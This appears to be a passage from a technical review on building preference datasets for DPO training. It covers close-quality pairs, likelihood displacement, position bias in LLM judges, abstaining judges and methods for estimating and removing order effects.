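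They attribute the harm to difficulty that exceeds the model's capacity, citing as evidence that the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not restore performance, which they take as a sign that wrong labels are not the main cause. That test can rule out labels that are mostly backwards, but it is a poor test for random ones. If half of the labels in a group are wrong, half are still wrong after all of them are reversed. Labels that follow answer order on close pairs are also wrong about half the time when the order is random.

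The gains from Selective DPO did not carry over well when Pang and colleagues evaluated it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On LLaMA-3-8B, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was slightly lower than DPO's (8.9% against 9.4%). On the instruction-tuned version, its raw win rate was 1.1%, against 20.3% for DPO. The different judge and tuning may explain some of this.

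Pang and colleagues cite Xu, Fu and colleagues as evidence that filtering out difficult pairs can hurt DPO. The study is weaker support than they imply, because its filters removed pairs based on the responses' safety labels, not on how close the responses were. DPO's safety rate also rose under both filters, and only PPO's fell. The study does show that the same filter can help one training method and hurt another.

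Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that filtering damages coverage. They scored five public DPO datasets with an independent reward model, and in four of them it scored the chosen response higher on only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a mixture that kept a pair only if the reward model scored the chosen response higher, that score was high enough and the prompt was of good quality. This first mixture had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

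On average the smaller mixture trained slightly better models. But Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than with TuluDPO on instruction following (79.4% against 80.4%), on the MATH benchmark (21.2% against 22.7%) and on code. The filter had changed the mix of tasks. Information-seeking prompts had fallen from 48.6% of the data to 28.5%, and reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%. (Elsewhere the paper puts TuluDPO's information-seeking share at 38%, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.)

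Djuhera and colleagues repaired this by adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. Instruction following rose to 81.1%, MATH to 23.6%, and the average over all 14 benchmarks from 54.2% to 56.0%. The last 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the data, raised that average by 0.7 points. Each step also added data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage. It does show that a filter can pass every label-quality check and still remove data the model needed. A developer can find the loss by comparing the task mix before and after filtering.

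### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the *preferred* response less likely, is another explanation for the harm from close pairs, besides mislabelling and limited capacity. The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the odds of the preferred response A over the rejected response B. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of 0.10, and training lowers A to 0.05 and B to 0.005. The odds of A over B have risen tenfold, so the loss has fallen. But the policy now produces A half as often, and the other 0.145 of probability has moved to unlabelled responses.

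This is more likely when A and B have similar internal representations, since lowering the probability of B then tends to lower that of A as well. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) measures the similarity with the CHES score. Add up the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of each response to get h_A and h_B, where A is the preferred response. The score is

h_A · h_B − ‖h_A‖²

and a higher value means more similar responses. The paper finds that choosing the training pairs more carefully works better against displacement than adding a term to the loss that favours the preferred response.

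Pairs that are close in quality need not have similar representations, however. Two equally good essays can share almost no sentences, and two nearly identical proofs can differ in quality because one has a wrong sign. Pang and colleagues checked a related measure, the similarity of text embeddings, on UltraFeedback and found that pairs with larger rating differences tended to have more similar embeddings. This was the reverse of what they expected, and they attributed it to the embedding model's limitations.

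The same study also tested existing remedies for displacement on LLaMA-3-8B, and none did as well as ordinary DPO on all the data, which had a raw win rate of 16.8%. Filtering by CHES score gave 11.9% when keeping half of the data and 13.9% when keeping 90%. Three modified losses gave between 4.0% and 8.5%, which matches the finding that curation works better than changing the loss. Displacement may therefore explain only part of the harm from close pairs, or these remedies may have side effects that do more harm than displacement itself.

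### Ways to keep close pairs

A pipeline can keep close pairs out of the DPO loss without discarding them. MixDPO, from Pang and colleagues, trains first on the wide pairs with DPO, in order of difficulty, and then on the close pairs with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT step raises the probability of the preferred response without pushing the other response down, so it cannot cause displacement. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second.

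| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% / 10.2% | 2.4% / 1.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% / 16.8% | 5.1% / 4.7% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% / 30.4% | 3.9% / 5.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% / 36.7% | 7.7% / 6.7% |

The gains on this benchmark are large but less secure than they look in the table. With LLaMA-3-8B, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, and DPO won 20.4%. With a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, MixDPO tied with Selective DPO on the raw win rate. Pang and colleagues also chose MixDPO's learning rate by comparing several, while most of the baselines were models others had already trained.

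MixDPO's results depend heavily on the threshold. It sent 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5 to SFT. Raising the threshold to 1 cut the length-controlled rate to 6.5%. Raising it to 1.5 sent about half of the data to SFT and cut the raw rate to 2.6%, well below the starting model's. SFT on close pairs seems to help only in small amounts. It also teaches which of two close responses is better only through the choice of response to imitate. In the earlier example, if position decided the winner in each clarity pair, half of the imitated responses would be unclear.

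Soft labels can preserve the preference that filtering removes. The judge in that example gives the clearer response log-odds of 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. Its hard verdicts flip with the order, but the log-odds average 0.5, which is its true preference for clarity. This works best with a judge that answers directly. Soft labels also set a small target gap for a close pair, whereas hard labels set no limit on the gap. Pang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both trained their DPO models on hard labels, so the label format may have caused some of the harm they found.

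Filtering discards fewer close pairs when the judge has a smaller order effect. *J4R* trains judges to reduce this effect with a variant of group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others in its group. The variant treats the two orders of a pair as equivalent starting points, so a judge gets the highest reward when it is right in both. The judges became more consistent and more accurate.

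*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) measures how much such training reduces order effects. A model ranks several responses to a prompt, and the top and bottom responses become the chosen and rejected responses of a preference pair. The researchers shuffled the candidates and counted how often two shuffles produced different pairs. On RewardBench-2, a benchmark for reward models, Qwen3-4B changed the pair 76.3% of the time without any correction, 49.6% with order averaging and 35.6% after training for consistent rankings. On the hardest of the five collections, the trained model still changed the pair 81.8% of the time. These figures come from one small model and a single random seed. They also count a change at either end of the ranking, so they are higher than flip rates for two responses.

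Human labels are the remaining option, and the flipped pairs are an obvious place to spend them. People disagree most on close pairs too, so a developer still needs some way to tell careful labels from careless ones. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, do this for ordinary chatbot users who pick between two responses. They generate the responses with two different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should prefer the stronger model's responses more often, while a careless user picks at random. In their model, the probability that user j picks the first model's response is

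½ + η_j · (p − ½)

where p is the share of all people who would pick it and η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. An algorithm estimates η_j from each user's record, and the pipeline keeps only the labels of attentive users. With responses from a Qwen 7B and a Llama 8B model, the trained model's win rate was 60% without the filter, 64% with it, and 67% with an ideal filter that knew each user's true attentiveness.

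This filter removes people rather than pairs. It keeps an attentive user's close comparisons, so it avoids the systematic loss of close pairs that order filtering causes. The same idea could apply to a panel of judges, by dropping a judge with a very large order effect instead of the pairs on which its answer flips. A drawback is that a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style will look careless and be removed. Cai and Li also need to know in advance how often people prefer the stronger model, because a careful user comparing two similar models has the same record as a careless user comparing two very different ones. They suggest estimating this rate from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts.

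## Gathering more evidence on each pair

Instead of discarding a close comparison, a pipeline can query the judge several times, have it write out its reasons, or send the pair to a person. Repeated queries correct random errors in the verdicts, but they don't remove the order effect unless some of them show the answers in the opposite order.

### Reasons first, then several scores

Wang and colleagues tried this on 2023-era judges with Multiple Evidence Calibration. The usual Vicuna prompt asked for two scores followed by an explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the scores cannot affect them. The revised prompt asks the judge to compare the responses in writing before scoring them. The pipeline samples k evaluations at temperature 1, with the responses in one order or, with Balanced Position Calibration, in both, and averages the scores.

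The table shows how often each version matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on the 80 Vicuna questions, where ties were allowed.

| Method | Evaluations per question | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 cost, 80 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 1 | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
| Reasons first | 1 | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
| Reasons first, one order | 3 | 58.7% | 53.2% | $3.19 |
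| Reasons first, one order | 6 | 60.9% | 55.6% | $4.98 |
| Reasons first, three in each order | 6 | 62.5% | 58.8% | $6.38 |

For ChatGPT, most of the gain came from putting the reasons first, which required no extra samples. For GPT-4, taking extra samples helped about as much as putting the reasons first. These gains are small for a test of this size, where one question is worth 1.25 points. Both judge models are also now old.

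Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT as judge with k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 samples. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell slightly, and they settled on k = 3. Temperatures of 0.2 and 1.4 both did worse than values in between. They attribute this to samples at a low temperature being too alike for averaging to add much, and to a high temperature making the evaluations themselves worse.

### Sampling noise and the order effect

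Averaging repeated samples reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the order effect if every sample presents the answers in the same order. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.5 and b = 1, the share of verdicts for A approaches 0.82 as samples accumulate with A first, compared with 0.62 for a judge without an order effect.

The expected squared error of that share is the variance, 0.149/k for k samples, plus the square of the lasting error, 0.195² ≈ 0.038. The two parts are equal at about four samples. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the order effect, so further samples in the same order help little. Six verdicts in one order have an expected squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.033 for three in each order. With both orders, the lasting error is only 0.025 (the shrinkage from averaging probabilities), so noise contributes more error than the lasting error does until the pipeline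 has drawn about 150 verdicts per order.

Unlike recording the share, majority voting within each order turns a judge that samples its verdicts into one that always gives its more likely answer. The majority picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, because the judge prefers A with probability only 0.38 in the second order. The order effect therefore decides the outcome on every close pair, and a consistency filter would discard those pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that survive the filter when b = 1, calculated from the additive order model with independent samples.

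| Gap Δ | One verdict per order | Majority of 5 per order | Majority of 25 per order | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1 |

The extra votes make the flip rate rise among close pairs and fall among pairs with wide gaps. They also inflate the reward scale. At a gap of 0.5, the filtered labels have log-odds of 1.0 with one verdict per order and 2.1 with a majority of five. Developers who want to filter should therefore collect one verdict per order. If they have already collected many, they should keep the vote shares instead of the majorities.

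### When written reasoning makes order matter more

Multiple Evidence Calibration has a judge reason before scoring and averages the scores from several samples. With three samples, this reduced the share of 80 questions on which ChatGPT's verdict changed with the answer order to 35.0%, from 82.5% when it gave scores first. When the prompt asked for a choice between the responses instead of scores, the rate fell only from 50.0% to 42.5%. Both comparisons change the reasoning and the number of samples together, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning first.

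Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, isolated the effect of reasoning by running four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. They took each judge's preference from its token probabilities. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured how much that preference changed when the two responses swapped places. The table covers the prompts that force a choice between two responses.

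| Judge and dataset | Absolute difference, reasons first | Absolute difference, direct answer | Squared difference, reasons first | Squared difference, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

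They tested five answer formats for each judge and dataset. The squared difference was lower without reasoning in all 20 cases, sometimes only slightly and sometimes by more than half, but the absolute difference was lower with reasoning in 7 of the 20.

Squaring gives large differences more weight. For GPT-4o with reasoning on RewardBench, the absolute and squared differences are almost equal (0.086 and 0.083). Because each difference lies between 0 and 1, nearly all of the total must come from complete reversals, in which the judge is almost certain of A in one order and almost certain of B in the other. This must have happened on about 8% of pairs. Without reasoning, the total difference was the same but was spread over many more pairs in smaller shifts.

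Reasoning can produce complete reversals because the judge follows a single line of argument. Suppose 60% of the explanations a judge might write favour A when A comes first, and 40% do when A comes second. A judge that answered directly with those probabilities would shift by 0.2 between orders, a squared difference of 0.04. A judge that writes one explanation first will usually end with a probability close to 0 or 1. If its explanation favours A in one order and B in the other, the squared difference is nearly 1. Consistent with this, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts on RewardBench was 0.065 for direct answers and 0.002 after reasoning.

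Lower order sensitivity did not always come with higher accuracy. In the forced choice, reasoning raised the accuracy of all three smaller judges on both datasets. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3% but lowered it on RewardBench from 90.5% to 88.6%.

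Even when a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict's probabilities contain useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, letting it reason first and call ties. Accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the final verdicts from the two answer orders, counting opposite verdicts as a tie worth half a point. It rose to 73.1% when they instead pooled the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner. The judge was often more confident in one order, and its verdict in that order was right more often.

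Their explanations came from a single greedy run, and they did not test averaging over many reasoned runs. Sampling several explanations per order, as Multiple Evidence Calibration does, should restore part of the lost spread, because three samples can give a vote share of one third or two thirds. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since reasoning first may well make fewer verdicts change while making each change more complete. For soft labels, having a strong judge answer directly seems the better use of compute, while a weak judge probably needs to reason first and be sampled several times. Neither study included models trained to reason at length before answering.

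### Sending uncertain pairs to people

Disagreement among the samples can also show where a human label is worth buying. In Human-in-the-Loop Calibration, Wang and colleagues take the 2k verdicts from both orders, work out the shares of wins, ties and losses for one response, and compute their entropy:

−Σ p · ln p, summed over win, tie and loss

The entropy is zero if all the verdicts agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between wins and losses. The pipeline sends the pairs with the highest entropy to people and keeps the judge's label on the rest.

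The verdicts have to come from both orders. A judge with b = 4.7 picks the first response almost every time when two responses are equally good, so six samples in one order would agree, the entropy would be close to zero, and the pair would look settled. Three samples in each order would split evenly and give the highest entropy. In the experiment with ChatGPT, choosing pairs by entropy from both orders worked better than choosing them by entropy from six verdicts in one order, and both worked better than choosing at random.

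With 20% of the questions sent to people, agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8% for GPT-4 and from 58.8% to 71.3% for ChatGPT. Both final figures are close to the average single annotator's 71.7%.

Reviewing 16 of the 80 questions at random would have produced much of this gain. The reviewers were apparently the same three annotators whose majority vote served as the reference, in which case every reviewed question automatically counted as correct. Random review would then have fixed about 6 of GPT-4's 30 errors, while the entropy rule fixed 9. For ChatGPT, random review would have fixed about 6 or 7 errors, and the entropy rule fixed 10.

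Wang and colleagues report a cost saving of up to 39%, but that figure depends on comparing three people judging 16 questions with one person judging all 80. At their rate of three minutes per judgment, reviewing a fifth of a 100,000-pair training set with three people per pair would take 3,000 hours.

The rule works poorly for judges with a very large order effect. At b = 4.7, a pair with a gap of 2 has an average probability of 0.53, so its entropy is nearly as high as that of a pair with no gap. Almost every pair then looks like a candidate for review.

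### Judges that abstain

Some recent methods use the uncertainty score to give a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The developer picks a tolerable error rate and uses a set of pairs with human labels (the calibration set) to find the matching cut-off for the score. The judge then labels pairs that score below the cut-off and abstains on the rest.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use two calls per pair:

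1. The judge compares the pair in both orders, and the pipeline averages the two probabilities for A, as Lee and colleagues do for their soft labels.
2. The entropy of this average is the uncertainty score. An average of 0.95 gives 0.20, and an average of 0.5 gives the maximum of 0.69.
3. On the calibration set, each accepted label scores −α if it is right and 1 − α if it is wrong, where α is the tolerated error rate. The cut-off is the highest one at which these scores add up to −1 or less.
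4. The pipeline labels new pairs below the cut-off and leaves out the others.

With α = 0.10, each wrong label needs nine right labels to balance it, and the −1 requires ten more right labels as a margin for the pair the judge has not yet seen. If the new pairs come from the same distribution as the calibration pairs, the expected share of wrong labels among accepted labels is then at most 10%.

The share of pairs still labelled at this error rate varies enormously with the data:

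| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety preferences) | 13.9% | 20.0% | not tested | not tested |
| JudgeBench (hard reasoning and knowledge) | 2.3% | 11.4% | not tested | not tested |

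If the judges had labelled every MT-Bench pair, 22% to 27% of the labels would have been wrong. Tightening the limit to 5% reduced the share of pairs accepted to between 1.8% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 7.2% (Llama-3.1-70B). Badshah and colleagues removed all pairs that people had called ties. A real pipeline has no such labels in advance, so it would probably accept a smaller share.

Abstaining discards more close comparisons than the consistency filter does. If the cut-off is an averaged probability of at least 0.95, a pair needs a gap of about 2.9 to pass when there is no order effect, 3.4 when b = 1, and 6.9 when b = 4.7. Averaging the two orders keeps position from making the judge confidently wrong, but only by making it abstain.

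The guarantee also depends on the calibration set. About 200 labelled pairs were enough to get most of the achievable coverage. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the calibration labels at random, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 2.2%. The error rate still stayed below the limit. However, a cut-off set on RewardBench and applied to Chatbot Arena exceeded the limit, with error rates of up to 20%. A training pipeline produces new responses as its policy changes, so it would need fresh human labels from time to time.

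#### What the error rate counts

A 10% error limit can also apply to all pairs, including those on which the judge abstains, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on accepted labels. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this weaker limit. On its set of social-chat comparisons, a single judge labelled 34.6% of pairs and mislabelled 10.3% of all pairs, so about 30% of its labels were wrong. For training data, the limit on accepted labels is the relevant one.

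Their results do suggest that varied evidence helps. They queried one model three times with different prompts and random seeds and combined the three answers by vote. This raised the share of labelled social-chat pairs to 49.5%, with about 20% of those labels wrong. Swapping the order and averaging changed accuracy by −1.9, +0.9 and +0.8 points on their three datasets, and they conclude that position bias is largely solved at current model sizes. But accuracy is a weak test of position bias, because a judge that sees one random order is already right half the time on pairs whose verdict flips. Averaging may therefore change accuracy only slightly even when the order effect is large.

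In a panel of different models, one model's scores may stay within a much narrower range than another's. A shared cut-off then makes the narrow-range judge abstain on nearly every pair. Cheng and colleagues first set the ratio between the judges' cut-offs, then raise or lower them all together. On the social-chat data, their panel labelled 46.2% of pairs and left the rest to people.

#### Votes as a confidence score

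Trust-or-Escalate (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) runs the judge several times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and estimates confidence from how often the runs agree instead of from token probabilities. In the comparison by Badshah and colleagues, which used five runs, the method labelled 17% to 23% of MT-Bench pairs at the 10% limit. With five votes, the majority can only be three, four or five, and in practice only the unanimous pairs passed.

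Agreement among five sampled verdicts, combined by majority vote, was a worse confidence score than the entropy from both orders. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the agreement score was higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. Entropy from both orders gave the correct verdict higher confidence 78% of the time, and the consistency filter's check of whether the two orders agree did so 68% of the time.

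The majority vote picked the right winner 83.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the averaged probabilities. Removing sampling noise cannot explain this gap, because with enough votes, the majority from a judge that answers directly is its most likely answer, which was right only 75.2% of the time. Perhaps the judge could reason before answering in the sampled runs.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends only uncertain cases to a second evaluation mode before the judge can abstain. This labels more cases than abstention alone while keeping a bound on errors among accepted verdicts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee from pairs to larger sets of responses, which would suit pipelines that draw several responses to each prompt.

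### Calls per usable label

The table compares the main schemes by the number of judge calls they need per labelled pair. The rows marked "calculated" use the additive model with b = 1 and equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.5, 2 and 4. The abstaining judges' figures are for MT-Bench with a 10% limit.

| Scheme | Calls per pair | Pairs labelled | Calls per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict in a random order | 1 | 100% | 1 |
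| Both orders, averaged or tied | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Both orders, flips discarded (calculated) | 2 | 69% | 2.9 |
| Three reasoned samples in each order | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Majority of five in each order, flips discarded (calculated) | 10 | 72% | 14 |
| *SCOPE*, Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 54% | 3.7 |
| *SCOPE*, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 25% | 8.1 |
| Trust-or-Escalate | 5 | 17–23% | 22–29 |

These numbers vary a lot with the judge and the data. At b = 4.7, discarding flips takes about 14 calls per label instead of 2.9, and *SCOPE* with Qwen2.5-7B takes about 87 on JudgeBench.

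On MT-Bench, 100 single calls to Llama-3.1-70B would produce about 75 correct and 25 wrong labels. The same 100 calls under *SCOPE* would produce about 27 labels, 24 or 25 of them correct. A reward model that tolerates random errors may learn more from the 100 single-call labels, but errors caused by length or style are not random and would recur throughout the larger set.

Calls also differ in cost. In the GPT-4 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the first reasoned sample on 80 questions cost $2.00 and each further sample in the same order about $0.60, because the prompt is billed only once per order. Reading a token probability directly costs almost nothing beyond the prompt, so two direct calls can be cheaper than one reasoned call. Human work differs too. An abstaining judge needs a few hundred labels regardless of the number of pairs, until the data changes, while Human-in-the-Loop Calibration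 needs 60 human judgments for every 100 pairs.

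## Estimating the order effect and removing it

Averaging, tying and filtering all need at least two judge calls for every pair. A developer can instead estimate the judge's order effect once, from many comparisons, and subtract it from every label. If the estimate is good, most pairs need only one call.

Developers usually estimate the order effect by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For each verdict, they record which two responses competed, which came first and which won. The regression has one unknown reward per response and one unknown order effect b for the judge, combined as in the additive order model. Fitting finds the values that make the recorded verdicts most likely. Developers then drop b, so the corrected probability that A beats B is σ(r_A − r_B).

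### Which comparisons reveal the order effect

The regression works only if the data can separate a response's quality from the effect of its position. Cai and colleagues, who fit this model to every judge in DIAL, prove when that is possible. The comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through other responses, and at least one closed loop of comparisons must have a nonzero total, counting +1 for each step that leaves the response shown first and −1 for each step that leaves the response shown second. A nonzero total means the data determine b.

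A pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop, and its log-odds sum to 2b. Longer loops also work, so a pipeline can estimate b without swapping any pairs. In the earlier example of three labels that no set of rewards could fit, A came first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The log-odds were 1.5 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.5 for C over A. The reward gaps alone would sum to zero around the loop, so the total of 3.0 is entirely order effect. It equals 3b, so b = 1.

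Any loop with an odd number of steps passes, because an odd number of +1s and −1s cannot add up to zero. A pipeline that draws three responses to each prompt and compares every pair once can therefore identify b, whichever response comes first in each comparison.

A loop of four comparisons can fail to identify the order effect. Suppose A and C come from a new model, B and D come from an old one, and every comparison shows a new response first and an old one second. Each step from a new response to an old one counts +1 and each step back counts −1, so every loop adds up to zero. Raising the rewards of A and C by 1 then explains the verdicts just as well as setting b = 1, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

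### DIAL's experiments

DIAL extracts the ranking shared by all judges' corrected rewards, then uses a small number of human comparisons to set its scale. An adaptive version also uses the human comparisons to change the ranking.

Cai and colleagues first tested this in simulations with ten items and four judges, where one item of each pair came first 75% of the time. Most of the simulated order effects were between 0.3 and 1.2 in size. With 20,000 judgments, the typical error in the fitted b was 0.039, compared with 0.68 for methods that assume no order effect. The error was larger when each judge also had a random leaning on each pair that the regression does not model, but it fell from 0.37 with 400 judgments to 0.11 with 12,800.

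In a simulation with 200 human comparisons or fewer, the version of DIAL that keeps the judges' ranking fixed reached a Kendall's τ of 0.98 with the true human ranking (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), while the human comparisons alone reached 0.75. The simulation makes the judges' shared ranking identical to the human one, so this result shows that DIAL can remove an order effect but doesn't test whether real judges agree with people.

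The real data are the 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. For a stress test, Cai and colleagues took the five most order-sensitive judges, kept all their judgments in one order and only 5% of the swapped copies, and predicted held-out human preferences. A regression that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse, while DIAL stayed stable on all three benchmarks. They then added eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time regardless of content. In the model, such a judge has b = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and equal rewards for all responses, so the order term can account for all its choices. DIAL again stayed stable, while the methods without an order term got worse.

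These tests do not show whether a fitted b works better than swapping every pair. Score averaging needs the swapped judgments that the stress test removes, so Cai and colleagues could not include it in that test.

### From chatbots to single responses

DIAL assigns rewards to chatbots, and the three benchmarks contain 20, 6 and 5 of them. On Chatbot Arena, each judge compared each pair of chatbots about 76 times on average. A preference dataset has far less repetition, and the regression fails predictably when there is too little.

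Suppose every response appears in only one pair, and the judge gives one verdict per order. If the same response wins twice, the best-fitting gap is infinite and the pair contributes nothing to the estimate of b. If the verdict flips, the best-fitting gap is zero, and the probability of the two verdicts is σ(b)² when the first position won twice and σ(−b)² when the second position did. The fit is then best at

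b = ln(F / S)

which is twice the correct value of ½ · ln(F/S). Subtracting it would leave an order effect as large as the original in the opposite direction. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameter problem, and it arises when the number of unknowns grows as fast as the data.

A developer can avoid it by calculating b directly from F and S, or from token probabilities as half the difference between the two log-odds. This takes fairly few swapped pairs. For a judge with b = 1 and equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.5, 2 and 4, 1,000 swapped pairs produce about 270 double wins for the first position and 37 for the second, which gives b a standard error of about 0.09. Labeling a dataset of 100,000 pairs then takes 101,000 calls, compared with 200,000 if every pair is swapped.

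The remaining pairs have one verdict each. With soft labels, the developer subtracts b from the log-odds of whichever response came first. With b = 1, a label of 0.82 for A in first position has its log-odds reduced from 1.5 to 0.5, which gives a corrected label of 0.62. A hard label has no log-odds to shift, but the reward model's loss can include the order effect. For a pair with A first, σ(r_A − r_B + b) replaces σ(r_A − r_B), so the loss attributes part of A's win to its position. This loss follows from the additive model, but none of the studies discussed here trained a reward model with it.

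### A likelihood for swapped pairs

*BayesJudge* also has one order term per judge, but it gives each pair its own preference instead of assigning a reward to each response. A pair has two unknowns: θ, which is half the gap Δ, and τ, which controls how likely a tie is. The judge's order term β is half of b. When A comes first, the three possible verdicts have the weights

A wins: e^(θ + β)   tie: e^τ   B wins: e^(−θ − β)

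and the probability of each is its share of the total. When A comes second, the sign of β changes. The paired-swap likelihood is the probability of the verdict in one order times the probability of the verdict in the other. As in the analysis of the consistency filter, a double win for one response is evidence about θ, and a double win for one position is evidence about β.

*BayesJudge* processes the pairs one at a time:

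1. It keeps many candidate values for the order terms, each with a weight.
2. For each candidate, it finds the θ and τ that best explain both verdicts on the new pair, along with any human labels.
3. It raises the weights of the candidates under which those labels were more probable.
4. It outputs probabilities for A, a tie and B, and updates its record of each human annotator's typical errors.

The output is a soft label that treats a tie as a separate outcome. *BayesJudge* needs both orders because its pairs share no responses, so the only loops come from judging the same pair in both orders. In a test on 1,000 synthetic pairs, the estimate of β from both orders was 0.01 for a judge built to have no order effect and 1.40 (b = 2.8) for a judge built to favour the first position. The estimate from one order per pair remained clearly biased.

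On held-out synthetic pairs, removing the order term lowered the average log-likelihood from −5.34 to −5.87, so the model gave the actual labels about 41% less probability. Ignoring the human annotators' errors lowered it by only 0.03. The artificial judge's large bias partly explains the difference, so the order term would matter less for a mildly biased judge.

Giving each pair its own preference could cause the doubling problem, but *BayesJudge* limits it with a prior that discourages extreme values. Its estimate was close to the one from F and S for two of the three real judges measured earlier.

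In the experiment on real data from SummEval, adding GPT-4o-mini's corrected verdicts to human labels raised accuracy in predicting the labels of held-out experts from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. Removing the order effect therefore does not settle whose preferences the labels should reflect. The paper also leaves open whether its probabilities are useful for selecting training data.

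### Recalibration without labels

Subtracting a constant b applies the same log-odds correction to every verdict. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lets the correction depend on the judge's probability. It learns a function g that converts a raw probability into a corrected one, using swapped prompts and no human labels.

The method also deals with a judge's preference for certain answer letters. Suppose response x has the letter A and comes first, and response y has the letter B. CalibraEval proceeds as follows:

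1. It asks the judge about the pair in three layouts: the original one, one with the labelled responses in reverse order (B before A), and one that keeps A before B but gives y the letter A and x the letter B.
2. It reads the probability of the token "A" in each layout and calls these s₀, s₁ and s₂.
3. It searches for an increasing function g. In the first two layouts A stands for x, so g(s₀) should equal g(s₁). In the third A stands for y, so g(s₀) and g(s₂) should add up to 1.
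4. It adjusts g by gradient descent to reduce the squared violations of these two rules. A function that always returned one half would satisfy both, so the loss also has a term, −λ(g(s₀) − g(s₂))², that rewards the function for separating the responses.
5. It interpolates g between the observed probabilities and applies it to other pairs, which need only one layout each.

Because g must be increasing, a higher raw probability never becomes a lower corrected one. If the letter A always comes first and the additive model holds, subtracting b from the log-odds satisfies the sum rule exactly, so g can be a constant shift in log-odds.

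The separating term can distort soft labels. Among the functions that obey both rules, the loss is lowest for one that sends every probability to 0 or 1, even for a judge with no order effect. How far the corrected probabilities spread therefore depends on where the optimisation stops. CalibraEval can help identify the winner, but its outputs are not reliable estimates of the reward gap. The experiments measured consistency and accuracy, which are little affected by this spread.

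The table shows how well each judge's verdicts agreed across layouts, measured by Fleiss' kappa and averaged over RewardBench, MT-Bench and PreferenceBench. A kappa of 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. "Instruction" means adding a request to ignore answer order, letters and length. Pride is an earlier method that divides each letter's probability by its average across layouts.

| Judge | No correction | Instruction | Pride | CalibraEval |
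|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
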